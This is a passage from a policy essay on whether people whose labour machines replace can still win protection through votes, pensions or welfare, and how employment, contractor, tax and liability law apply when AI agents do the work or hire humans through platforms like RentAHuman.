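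Parliament's refusal to help weavers in 1808 counts against the view that reform depended on owners needing workers. The cotton trade could not have run without weavers, yet Parliament gave them no more then than it did in 1835. Defenders of that view can reply that employers needed weavers as a group but could easily replace any one of them. That explains why weavers could not bargain for higher pay, but not why Parliament compensated slave owners and not weavers. Political representation is the more likely reason for that difference.

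Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before the Reform Act of 1832, and about one in five in England and Wales could afterwards. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* presents the Reform Act and the Factory Act of 1833 as signs that England learned from the weavers' collapse. The weavers themselves gained little from these reforms. Manchester and Leeds had no MPs of their own until 1832, and in 1835 Mark Philips of Manchester and Edward Baines of Leeds both spoke against the bill. The men who could vote for them mostly owned some property, and some were employers.

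The weavers therefore failed because they had both too little bargaining power to raise their own wages and too few votes to make Parliament pay them instead. Many members of Parliament also sincerely believed that regulating wages would do harm. No one can say whether weavers with the vote would have won compensation, but they would have had a better chance of getting money than of saving their trade.

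### The Poor Law

People without work had a right of sorts to public help. Each English parish taxed property to support its poor, and this spending more than doubled between 1780 and 1820. Boyer, in *Politics and Welfare*, attributes part of the rise to grain farmers, who laid off workers each winter and left the parish to support them until they were needed again.

Suppose a farmer dismissed eight men for twenty weeks and the parish gave each five shillings a week, or £40 in total. If the farmer paid a quarter of the parish's taxes, keeping the men nearby for the harvest would cost him £10, and other taxpayers would pay the remaining £30. In such cases, relief depended on employers needing workers. But Boyer also shows that for nearly three centuries the Poor Law supported old people, widows, children and disabled people, many of whom would never be useful to a farmer.

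The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 aimed to stop parishes from topping up low wages and to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse to get help. A weaver of forty years told the parliamentary inquiry that he expected to end up dependent on the new system and felt he did not deserve to.

Officials could not fully enforce the Act in the industrial north and midlands. According to The Victorian Web, they allowed relief outside the workhouse in Nottingham in 1837, when unemployment was severe. From 1841 they also allowed it in a number of northern districts, in return for supervised work. In Huddersfield, where resistance was violent, the home secretary had the instructions to local officials withdrawn. Relief at home was also much cheaper than a workhouse, according to the same site, so local taxpayers had their own reason to keep it. Poor people won this concession without votes or bargaining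 power, but it preserved only a meagre allowance.

### Why elites extended the vote

If the vote can protect people whom employers do not need, it matters how ordinary people got it. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. Elites could have offered money instead, but poor people had no reason to believe the payments would continue once the threat of revolution had passed.

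Suppose poor people can organise a revolt in one year out of ten, and a successful revolt would be worth 20 a year to each of them. In the dangerous year, the rich can pay each of them up to 50 to stay at home. If the rich pay nothing in the other nine years, the average is 5 a year, so revolt is the better choice. Giving poor people the vote would prevent revolt because they could then tax the rich in quiet years too. If the poor could revolt in five years out of ten, payments of 50 in those years would average 25, and the rich could prevent revolt without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why imperial Germany, which had a strong socialist movement, introduced social insurance before full democracy.

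In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested the theory on the Reform Act of 1832. In 1830, farm labourers across southern England had begun smashing the threshing machines that were taking away their winter work. Aidt and Franck counted these "Swing riots" within ten kilometres of each English constituency. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831, which suggests that voters who had seen the violence became more willing to share power.

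A later paper by Aidt and Franck, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), gives less weight to violence. It examines the vote of March 1831, when an early version of the reform bill passed its second reading by 302 to 301. Peaceful campaigning and the prospect of extra seats for their counties were important influences on members of Parliament. Violence in towns had some effect, but rural riots had none.

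The Swing rioters show that people can frighten a government into reform even as machines reduce the need for their work. But the Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and most farm labourers like the rioters could not vote until after 1884. The government also hanged 19 rioters and sent nearly 500 to Australia.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that if governments can use AI to prevent revolts, elites in undemocratic countries will have less reason to share power. Where people already have the vote, elites would have to take it away or make it meaningless. In a later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), they argue that elites are more tempted to overthrow a democracy when it taxes them heavily. A country that taxed AI companies enough to support most of its people might therefore give the companies' owners a stronger motive to attack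 its democracy.

### Pensioners

Retired people do little paid work, but rich countries spend about 8 per cent of national income on public pensions. One explanation is that pensioners earned the money through past work and contributions. If so, people whom AI replaces early in life could not expect similar treatment.

Early pensions suggest that people can win protection even when employers do not need them. In 1909, Britain began paying five shillings a week to poor people over seventy, without requiring contributions. Most recipients were women, who could not vote in parliamentary elections. In the United States, Ida May Fuller paid $24.75 in Social Security taxes, received the first monthly pension in 1940 and had collected almost $23,000 by her death in 1975. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court held that contributions do not give workers a property right to future benefits,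 so Congress can change those benefits.

Contributions still matter politically, because people who have paid in for decades feel entitled to a pension. Pensioners also vote more than young people. In the 2024 American presidential election, about three-quarters of citizens over 65 voted, compared with about half of those under 25. Younger voters may support pensions too, since they expect to grow old and might otherwise have to support their parents.

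But votes alone do not explain public pensions. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared countries between 1960 and 1990 in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004) and found that dictatorships spent about as much of national income on pensions as democracies with similar incomes and populations. Dictators may fear unrest, want to move older workers out of jobs, or share the common belief that old people deserve support.

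In the 2010s, the British government protected pensioners better than unemployed people of working age. It promised to raise the basic state pension by at least 2.5 per cent a year, but froze most working-age benefits for four years from 2016. In that time, a pension of £100 a week would rise to at least £110, while a frozen benefit of £100 stayed the same. Employers needed pensioners less than they needed unemployed younger people, so employers' needs cannot explain the difference. Pensioners' votes can explain it, as can the belief that younger people ought to work. People who lose their jobs to AI would do better if voters saw their situation as more like retirement than like a failure to find a job.

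### States that live on resources

Drago and Laine's comparison of AI with oil relies on disputed research. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found in 1995 that countries whose resource exports were large relative to their economies in 1971 grew more slowly from then until 1989. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that among 113 states, those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their governments could tax people lightly, buy support and pay for repression.

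Both studies mostly compare different countries, which may have been poor or undemocratic for other reasons. A country with little industry will also depend heavily on oil because it sells little else. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), therefore followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on natural resources.

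Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the damage began only in the 1970s, when many governments took over foreign oil companies and started collecting the profits themselves. If they are right, it matters who controls the money. A government that owned half of every large AI company, as Senator Sanders proposes, would also have a large income that did not depend on its citizens' work.

Good institutions seem to help. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006) that natural resources slowed growth where institutions were weak but not where they were strong. Three places with oil show how different the results can be.

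| Place | Government before oil | Use of the money | What people received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Established democracy | Taxes oil profits at 78 per cent and invests the state's oil income abroad | Public services, partly paid for by the fund |
| Alaska | Elected state government | Invests at least a quarter of its mineral royalties | A yearly dividend, $1,000 in 2025 |
| Equatorial Guinea | Dictatorship | President's family and allies controlled much of it | Little: about three-quarters were below the national poverty line in 2006 |

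Norway's fund held almost 20 trillion kroner at the end of 2024, or about 3.5 million for each resident. Governments aim to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year, under a rule that the main parties have broadly accepted. But most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay tax on their wages, so their government still has good reason to educate them and keep them healthy.

Popularity has not protected Alaska's dividend from cuts. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it roughly in half to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising much larger dividends, but the legislature repeatedly paid less than he wanted. For more than forty years Alaskans have kept a payment that does not depend on work, but they have not been able to guarantee its size.

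These comparisons show that a state can have a large income of this kind and still share it, and that being a democracy before the money arrives probably helps. Three hand-picked cases cannot show how likely a state is to share it. An AI company may also be able to move its computers or profits, whereas an oil company cannot move an oil field, and oil does not replace people in most jobs. Norway and Alaska are therefore evidence of how governments behave when they need less tax from workers, but not of how they behave when the economy needs few workers.

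Citizens are only about a tenth of Qatar's population, and most of those who work have government jobs. Private employers rely on migrants, who have weak rights and cannot form unions, while citizens receive generous benefits. If people won protection because employers needed them, one would expect the migrants to be better protected. Citizenship matters more in Qatar than being needed by employers, partly because rulers want their own people's loyalty.

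### AI and work in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, examined what politicians now propose for people affected by AI. They collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual search found 19,411 that might concern AI, and a language model identified 5,317 that connected AI with work. The model also classified whether speakers saw a threat or an opportunity, and which responses they proposed. A researcher coded 538 speeches by hand and agreed with the model in 97.8 per cent of cases on whether a speech concerned AI and work.

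| Proposed response | Examples | Share of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Enable and invest | Support for firms, infrastructure, national AI strategies | 55.2% |
| Regulate and restrict | Safeguards, worker voice, bans, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Train | Retraining, education in using AI | 20.6% |
| Compensate | Unemployment benefits, shorter hours, basic income | 2.3% |

Many of the proposals counted as regulation have little to do with replacing workers. More than a third concerned copyright, the media and creative work. Safeguards against displacement made up 27 per cent of them, or about 6 per cent of all the responses.

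Parties on the radical left mostly described AI as a threat and favoured restrictions. Greens were divided between restricting AI and investing in it, and social democrats leaned towards investment. Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right mainly saw an opportunity. Earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to support radical right parties, but their votes have not yet led these parties to demand protection from AI.

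Governing parties were keener on investment than opposition parties were, but the figures may not show that governments care more about AI companies than about workers. AI had displaced few people by April 2026, so there was little loss to compensate yet. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the losers may not have formed a large enough group. The data end before Sanders, Casar, Kelly and Wyden put forward their proposals in the United States. Speeches on AI and work made up only about 0.6 per cent of the total in early 2026, so a rise in unemployment could change the balance quickly.

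### Influence without a job

People who lost their economic value as workers would still have other ways to influence governments and businesses. AI could weaken each of these, but it could also strengthen some of them.

| Source of influence | What it requires | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Fair elections and reliable information | Cheap persuasion, but also better advice for voters |
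| Consumption | An income | Businesses may sell more to owners and to each other |
| Ownership | Savings, and courts that enforce property rights | Shares may gain value, but control may become concentrated |
| Protest | Large numbers, and police or soldiers who might refuse orders | Governments can find organisers sooner and rely on fewer people |
| Military service | An army that needs recruits | Drones and other weapons may replace soldiers |

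Voting is the most important, because a majority can vote itself an income whether or not its members work. But voters have to know what they are choosing. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots could change political opinions, and that the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Rival parties can use the same technology, so it does not necessarily favour the rich, but it would if a few companies controlled the chatbots that most people relied on.

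People have less independent power as consumers and owners. A boycott by people who live on benefits lasts only as long as the benefits do, and people without savings have no shares to vote.

Protest can work even when strikes do not. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence between 1900 and 2006. About half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. Large nonviolent campaigns often succeeded because soldiers, officials or workers stopped cooperating with the government. If AI did their jobs, the government might no longer need their cooperation. Surveillance is already weakening protest in China, where Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that it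 reduced later protests.

Military service has also helped people without property to make demands. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after millions had served in the First World War. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that mass conscription led governments to tax the rich heavily, because voters thought that those who had not fought should pay. A government that fights mainly with machines would face less of this pressure.

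### Evidence to look for as AI spreads

Most people still work, so neither side can yet cite a country that no longer needs most people's labour. Some developments would help decide between the two views.

| Development | Supports the view that protection depends on being needed | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many voters lose their jobs permanently | Governments cut their benefits although elections remain fair | Governments keep or raise the benefits for many years |
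| Tax revenue shifts from wages to AI companies | Spending on schools and health falls | Spending holds up |
| AI replaces workers in both democracies and dictatorships | Support declines in both | Democracies maintain it better |
| AI replaces one occupation but not another | Only workers who can still strike win new protection | Replaced workers win it too |

Comparing democracies with dictatorships would be especially useful, because it would separate the effect of having a vote from the effect of being needed by employers. Researchers would have to allow for differences in wealth, and for governments that spend generously because AI has made them rich.

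During the pandemic in 2020, many governments paid people who could not work, but they expected employers to need those people again within months. Support that lasted ten years after the jobs had gone would be much stronger evidence that people can win protection when employers do not need them.

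## How contractor status works when the contractor is a machine

A court today might treat the handloom weavers, who worked at home for a set price per piece, as independent contractors instead of employees. App companies have used contractor status to avoid most of an employer's duties to drivers and couriers. A business that uses AI agents can avoid nearly all of those duties, because no person does the work.

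### How courts tell employees from contractors

Control is the oldest test for distinguishing an employee from a contractor. In *Yewens v Noakes* (1880), the English judge George Bramwell described a servant as someone whose master could tell him how to do his work. Posner (2021), in *The Economic Basis of the Independent Contractor/Employee Distinction*, gives the example of a grocer, who can order a clerk to sweep the floor but would probably refuse the same order from a customer.

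For minimum wages and overtime, American federal law uses a broader test of economic dependence. Courts consider whether people rely on a business for work or are in business for themselves. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 defines employing people to include "suffer[ing] or permit[ting]" them to work. States had used similar words in child-labour laws to cover businesses that let middlemen bring in children. The cotton spinners who hired their own piecers were middlemen of this kind.

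The U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), announced on 19 November 2026, changes how federal wage law distinguishes employees from contractors. It takes effect on 22 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 rule that weighed six factors together. According to WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026), the new rule emphasises two "core" factors: the company's control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. When the rule was still a proposal, the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell (2026) explained that people look more like contractors if they set their own schedules, choose their projects and can work for competitors. The rule does not affect tax status or override state law, so a courier could be a contractor under federal wage law and an employee under California's.

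Under California's "ABC" test, people who work for a business are its employees unless the business proves three things:

- A: It does not control or direct how they do the work.
- B: The work is outside its usual business.
- C: They regularly run an independent business of the same kind.

A plumber who mends a leak in a bakery meets all three conditions. A driver who delivers parcels for a parcel company fails the second, even if the driver is free to choose when to work. California's supreme court adopted the test in 2018, and the legislature extended it starting in 2020. Voters exempted most app-based drivers later that year, after Uber and similar companies spent about $200 million on the campaign.

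Britain has a category between employee and contractor called a "worker", someone who agrees to do work personally for a person or company that is not simply a customer of the worker's own business. Workers are entitled to the minimum wage and paid holidays, but generally not to protection from unfair dismissal. In *Uber BV v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were workers, although Uber's contracts presented it as a booking agent for self-employed drivers. The court considered how the arrangement worked in practice. Uber set the fares and the contract terms, penalised drivers who refused too many trips, used passengers' ratings to manage drivers and restricted their contact with passengers. The court also held that drivers were working whenever they were logged in within their licensed area and ready to take trips, even without a passenger.

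In 2023 the same court held that Deliveroo's riders could not claim compulsory union recognition, mainly because they were free to send someone else in their place. Courts in other countries have also disagreed about Uber. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, in January 2026 an appeal court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion from *Aslam* about similar drivers. France's top court treated an Uber driver as an employee in 2020 but, JURIST reports, changed its position in July 2025 after Uber altered its app.

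### Why the law protects employees and not contractors

Posner argues that employees need protection because they become tied to one buyer of their work. Suppose an accountant spends five years learning a company's records and how its managers like to work. The accountant is now worth $100,000 a year to that company but only $80,000 to any other. The company can hold the salary near $80,000, since the accountant would gain nothing by leaving. Economists call this power labour monopsony. A union could raise the salary to $95,000 without the accountant losing the job, because the work would still be worth more than that to the company.

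A locksmith does much the same job in every house and learns little that is useful only to one customer, so if one customer offers too little, the locksmith can work for another. Posner therefore thinks contractors do not need employment law unless there are so few buyers that a contractor cannot find another.

Ownership of equipment matters too. A driver who owns the car can refuse an order the contract does not cover, while a driver who uses the passenger's car has to obey or leave. Owning the car also gives the driver more reason to look after it. Posner cites a study of American trucking by George Baker and Thomas Hubbard, who found that on-board computers substantially reduced the share of trucks owned by their drivers. Once companies could monitor how drivers treated a truck, they had less need for drivers to own it. Technology can therefore turn contractors into employees as well as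 the reverse.

This theory leaves out workers like the handloom weavers, who could often sell to several merchants but became poor because too many people were competing for the same work. Posner himself compares contractors with people who did piecework at home during the Industrial Revolution. In his view, employment law exists to correct the power of a single buyer, not to redistribute income, so it would not have been the right remedy for the weavers. Someone who thinks labour law should prevent poverty would protect many more contractors.

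The other main reason for the distinction is domination, one person's arbitrary power over another. In *Employees, Independent Contractors, and the Law of Roman Slavery*, MacDonald traces employment law back through the English law of master and servant to Roman slavery. English servants owed their masters obedience, while artisans and shopkeepers were the free workers. MacDonald, whose law firm represents employers, uses this history to argue that campaigners are wrong to treat contractors as less free than employees. But the same history supports protecting a courier whose income an app can cut off without explanation, because the company has arbitrary power over them whatever their contract says.

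Unless AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, neither reason applies to an AI agent, which has no wage that a single buyer could hold down and no life outside work for a manager to disrupt. The business that uses the agent may instead become tied to one supplier. Suppose a company spends $2 million adapting its records and procedures to one supplier's agents and would have to spend the same again to switch. The supplier could then charge up to $2 million more than its rivals before the company gained by leaving. Competition law and careful contracts can limit this, but labour law was not designed to protect the buyer.

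### The EU's rules for platform work

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is meant to bring app-based workers back under employment law. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and the European Commission estimates that one in five is wrongly classified as a contractor (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026).

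If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a person's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *Implementing the presumption of employment of the platform work directive* (2025) points out that earlier drafts contained a single presumption for the whole EU, whereas the final text leaves each country to create its own. A courier could therefore be an employee in one country and a contractor in another.

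The presumption does not apply to tax or social security cases unless a country extends it to them. This is a large gap, since the Commission estimates that governments lose up to €4 billion a year in taxes and contributions through misclassification.

Other protections cover contractors too. A platform must explain how its automated systems judge people's work, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

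EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Only four did so in time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists them as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania.

The Directive also deals with platforms that hire couriers through subcontractors. Countries must give those couriers the same protection, where appropriate by making the platform and the subcontractor jointly liable. The upper house of Germany's parliament has suggested going further by requiring platforms to employ couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support the idea. Germany has done this before in slaughtering and meat processing, where it banned the use of subcontracted workers in 2021 at all but small businesses.

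None of this applies to a platform without human workers. The Directive defines platform work as work "performed in the Union by an individual". If a delivery company replaced all its couriers with robots, it would no longer count as a digital labour platform, because organising people's work is part of the definition.

### An AI agent is neither an employee nor a contractor

An AI agent's working arrangements look like an employee's, because the user can direct every step and the agent has no business of its own. If the agent did a company's main work, the company could not prove any part of the ABC test. But courts apply these tests to people. The Fair Labor Standards Act defines an employee as "any individual employed by an employer", and British law requires a worker to be an individual who promises to work personally.

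An AI agent cannot be a contractor, because a contractor has to be a human being or a legal person such as a company, which can own property, make contracts and be sued. An agent cannot own the fee it earns or pay compensation for bad work. A business that uses an agent contracts with whoever supplies it, usually a software company. If the business instead downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers, it may have no such contract, and the agent is part of its equipment.

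Some of an employer's duties then disappear, while others continue in a smaller form at the supplier.

| Duty | What happens when an AI agent does the work | How a legislature could restore some of its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | Lapses | Require a minimum number of staff, or pay people a public income |
| Limits on hours | Lapse for the work itself but still protect people who supervise it | Limit when the business may operate |
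| Payroll contributions | Lapse for the user; the supplier pays them for its own staff | Charge the user on its spending on AI |
| Accident cover | Lapses for the replaced worker; the supplier covers its own technicians | Give everyone public accident cover |
| Collective bargaining | Lapses; the supplier's staff can bargain only with the supplier | Make businesses negotiate with remaining staff before they introduce AI |
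| Liability to third parties | Automatic liability for an employee's wrongs may lapse; the supplier may be liable for a defective product | Make the user liable as if the agent were an employee |

Losing accident cover may matter little, since fewer people are injured when machines do the dangerous work. The loss of wages and contributions matters more because people need an income and a pension whether or not they work.

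### A delivery firm with 100 drivers

Suppose an American firm employs 100 drivers at $40,000 a year each, a payroll of $4 million. Employers pay 7.65 per cent of wages towards Social Security pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, so the firm owes $306,000 a year. The drivers pay the same amount out of their wages.

The firm then turns all 100 drivers into contractors at the same pay. If the change is lawful, the firm no longer owes payroll tax. National Law Review notes that contractors have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or unemployment insurance. They also pay both halves of the payroll tax. On $40,000, ignoring business expenses, each driver owes about $5,650, compared with $3,060 as an employee.

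Finally, the firm leases self-driving vans and keeps two employees at $40,000 each. It owes 7.65 per cent of $80,000, or $6,120.

| | 100 employees | 100 contractors | Leased vans and two employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax paid by the firm | $306,000 | Nothing | $6,120 |
| Payroll tax paid by workers | $306,000 | About $565,000 | $6,120 |
| Total | $612,000 | About $565,000 | $12,240 |
| Minimum wage | All 100 | Nobody | Two people |
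| Unemployment insurance | All 100 | Nobody | Two people |
| Accident insurance | All 100 in most states | Usually nobody | Two people in many states |
| Health insurance, or a possible penalty for not offering it | Required | Not required | Not required below 50 full-time staff |
| Federal right to family leave | Most of them | Nobody | Nobody, because the firm has fewer than 50 staff |
| Main federal law against job discrimination | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply below 15 staff |
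| Right to form a union | All 100 | No protected right | Two people |
| Who pays if a driver or van carelessly injures a pedestrian | The firm | Usually the driver | The firm or the supplier, depending on the cause |

Making the drivers contractors moves most of the tax from the firm to them, so the government loses less than a tenth of its revenue from this payroll. If machines replace the drivers, it loses 98 per cent, and contractor law can do very little to recover that. Contractor law can correct much of the first change, since the firm would owe its $306,000 again if a court ruled that the contractors were really employees. But no ruling on employment status could restore the tax on drivers who no longer work there.

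The supplier takes over only a small part of the payroll tax the firm used to pay. If the supplier needed five technicians at $80,000 each to look after the vans, it would owe $30,600. The two companies together would pay $36,720, or 12 per cent of the original bill.

The two people who stay also lose some rights that they had when the firm employed 100, because many American employment laws apply only to firms with a minimum number of employees. A legislature could fix this by basing the thresholds on sales instead. A firm that still sold $10 million worth of goods a year would then owe its two employees the same leave as before.

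### Requiring a natural person

California has begun to require by law that certain workers be human. The Act, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2148* (2026), now defines both "a public school employee" and "a contractor performing services in a public school" as a natural person. The employees include teachers, principals, nurses and counsellors. The bill passed both houses with no votes against it, and the governor approved it on 30 June 2026.

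Under the Act, an AI tutor cannot count as the teacher when another part of California's education law requires one. The rule also covers contractors, so a school cannot avoid it by outsourcing. But the Act is only a definition. It does not set class sizes or stop a school from buying software that does most of a teacher's work. An earlier version would have protected educators who refused to use educational technology and required schools to let them turn it off, but legislators removed those stronger clauses.

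Read literally, the wording could also stop a cleaning company from being a school's contractor, because a company is a legal person but not a natural one. Courts will probably read the clause as covering the people who do the cleaning. Legislators who copy the rule elsewhere could avoid the problem by stating that a human being must perform the service, whoever holds the contract.

A natural-person rule is easier to defend in schools than in parcel delivery, where customers mainly want the parcel.

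### Treating the user as an employer for tax

A government could also leave employment status unchanged and make whoever uses a machine pay contributions as an employer would. Britain already does something similar for human workers. When a medium-sized or large business hires someone through that person's own company, it may have to arrange for income tax and national insurance, the British payroll contribution, to be deducted as if the person were an employee. This stops businesses from avoiding contributions by hiring through a company instead of employing the worker directly.

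A machine earns no wage on which to base the charge. The delivery firm's lease payments are one possible substitute. If the firm leases 100 vans for $15,000 a year each, it pays $1.5 million, and a charge of 7.65 per cent would raise $114,750. The rate would have to be 40 per cent to replace the $599,760 that the government lost when the drivers went.

Unlike a tax on each worker replaced, a charge on lease payments would treat new and old firms equally. But a firm could buy its vans instead of leasing them, so the government would also have to estimate a yearly cost for vans that firms own. Extending the charge to AI agents would raise the same questions of definition as a token tax. With both extensions, it would be simpler to call the charge a tax on machines than to treat the user as their employer.

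### Liability for an agent's acts

Under vicarious liability, employers generally have to compensate people whom their employees wrongfully injure in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This usually does not extend to independent contractors. MacDonald traces vicarious liability to Rome, where a slave had no legal standing, but many contracts the slave made counted as those of the master, who profited from the work. The master could also be responsible for the slave's wrongs.

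The lack of a similar rule for AI could encourage businesses to replace people. Suppose a company uses 1,000 AI agents, each with a one in 1,000 chance a year of causing $500,000 of harm to someone outside the company. The expected harm is $500,000 a year. If victims have to prove the company was careless, and only one in five can, the company pays $100,000 a year on average and the victims bear the other $400,000. A rival whose employees negligently caused the same harm would have to pay for all of it. The difference works like a subsidy of $400,000 a year for using AI.

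In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not reduce the care a person owes to others. Because an AI may have no intentions for a court to examine, they would judge its behaviour by an objective standard and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. JURIST notes that a generative agent can issue an unlawful instruction that its user never wrote or foresaw. The proposal would also deal with this problem, because under vicarious liability an employer can be responsible for an employee's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake.

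At least one tribunal, in Canada, has reached a similar result without new legislation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. But this was an easy case, because the airline had published the false information on its own website. Responsibility will be much harder to trace when an agent works for weeks without supervision and deals with many other companies.

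Agency law, the law on people who act for others, may be a poor model for AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt argues that the usual ways to control human agents, such as pay, monitoring and the threat of punishment, may not work on systems that make decisions quickly, on a large scale and for reasons that are hard to interpret. If so, liability has to influence the companies that build and use AI agents, since it cannot deter the agents themselves.

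Legislators then have to choose whether to hold the user or the developer liable. The user decides which tasks to delegate, while the developer can change how the model behaves for everyone. A discussion draft in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). A new EU directive on defective products treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system sold from 9 December 2026 will be able to claim compensation from its maker.

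Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, victims do not have to work out who was at fault when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer compensates them first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. A similar rule would require businesses to insure their AI agents. This would make AI slightly more expensive and remove the hidden subsidy, but it would save a job only where the machine was barely cheaper than the worker.

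### Legal personhood for AI

Some proposals would make AI systems legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for repairing damage they caused. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that an AI able to own property and make contracts would have something to lose, and so more reason to trade with people than to harm them.

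More than 150 specialists signed an open letter against the European Parliament's idea in 2018. *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, had already raised a central objection, that people could use an AI person to escape their own liability. Suppose an AI person has $10,000 and causes $500,000 of harm. The victims are left with $490,000 in uncompensated losses, while the business that set up the AI person keeps its earnings. A legislature could require the AI person to hold more money or insurance, but it could require the same of the business directly.

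A business can already put its AI agents into a small limited company, which raises much the same problem. *How to Count AIs* proposes using such companies to show which agent did what. That seems safer than giving rights to the agents themselves, because regulators already know how to license, audit and close a company.

Personhood would also do little for human workers. If an AI agent were entitled to a $15 minimum hourly wage and ran nonstop all year, its user would owe $131,400. That would discourage replacing workers, as a tax would, but the money would go to the agent or its owner, not to the people who had lost their jobs. The user could still give the agent the work of fifty clerks and pay one wage. Letting agents keep their earnings would remove a safeguard against the loss of human control described in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

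In the United States, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. These laws change little for labour reform, since a business can use AI agents just as freely when they have no rights.

### When AI agents hire people

RentAHuman is a website on which AI agents can hire people for tasks that need a body. It was already running on 6 February, when Pereira (2026) described it in *RentAHuman.ai*. Early jobs included checking that a shop existed, holding up a sign for a photograph and watering a tree, according to JURIST. People set up the agents, and workers send a photograph to prove they have finished, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The site holds the payment until workers send this proof.

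RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, which counts everyone who has offered to work, whether or not they have found any. Workers in Dallas Innovates' *‘RentAHuman’ Platform Includes North Texans Who Can Be Rented by AI Agents* asked for $30 to $79 an hour, but someone who charges $50 an hour and gets one hour of work a week earns only $50 a week. With so many profiles, workers may have to compete on price, much as the weavers did.

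Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which a person and an "electronic agent" can form a contract even if nobody on the other side reviews it. JURIST's commentary therefore goes too far in describing this as an arrangement that "no contract or labor law was written to govern". The agent's acts are those of the person or company using it, so an unpaid worker can sue that person or company. Finding them is harder, but a legislature could solve that problem by making the platform either identify every user or pay the worker itself.

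Software has also given people small jobs for many years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, lets customers' programs post tasks automatically. Under its *Participation Agreement*, the people who do these tasks are independent contractors. Now an AI agent may also decide for itself which tasks to post and whom to choose for them.

JURIST argues that the more exactly a machine specifies a task, the stronger the case that the person doing it is an employee. Posner's example of a locksmith suggests otherwise, because a customer can specify exactly which lock to fit and the locksmith is still a contractor. A person who photographs one building for one customer looks much like the locksmith. The case for employment would be stronger if an agent gave the same person work every day, tracked their movements and penalised them for refusing jobs, as Uber did.

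The Platform Work Directive would help only some of the people who take orders from AI agents. It applies to any service that meets its definition of a labour platform and organises work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. On such a platform, a human being, not an AI system, would have to decide whether to close someone's account. But the presumption of employment covers a person's relationship with the platform. If a customer's AI agent gives the orders and the platform only passes on payment, it may be hard to show that the platform controls the work.

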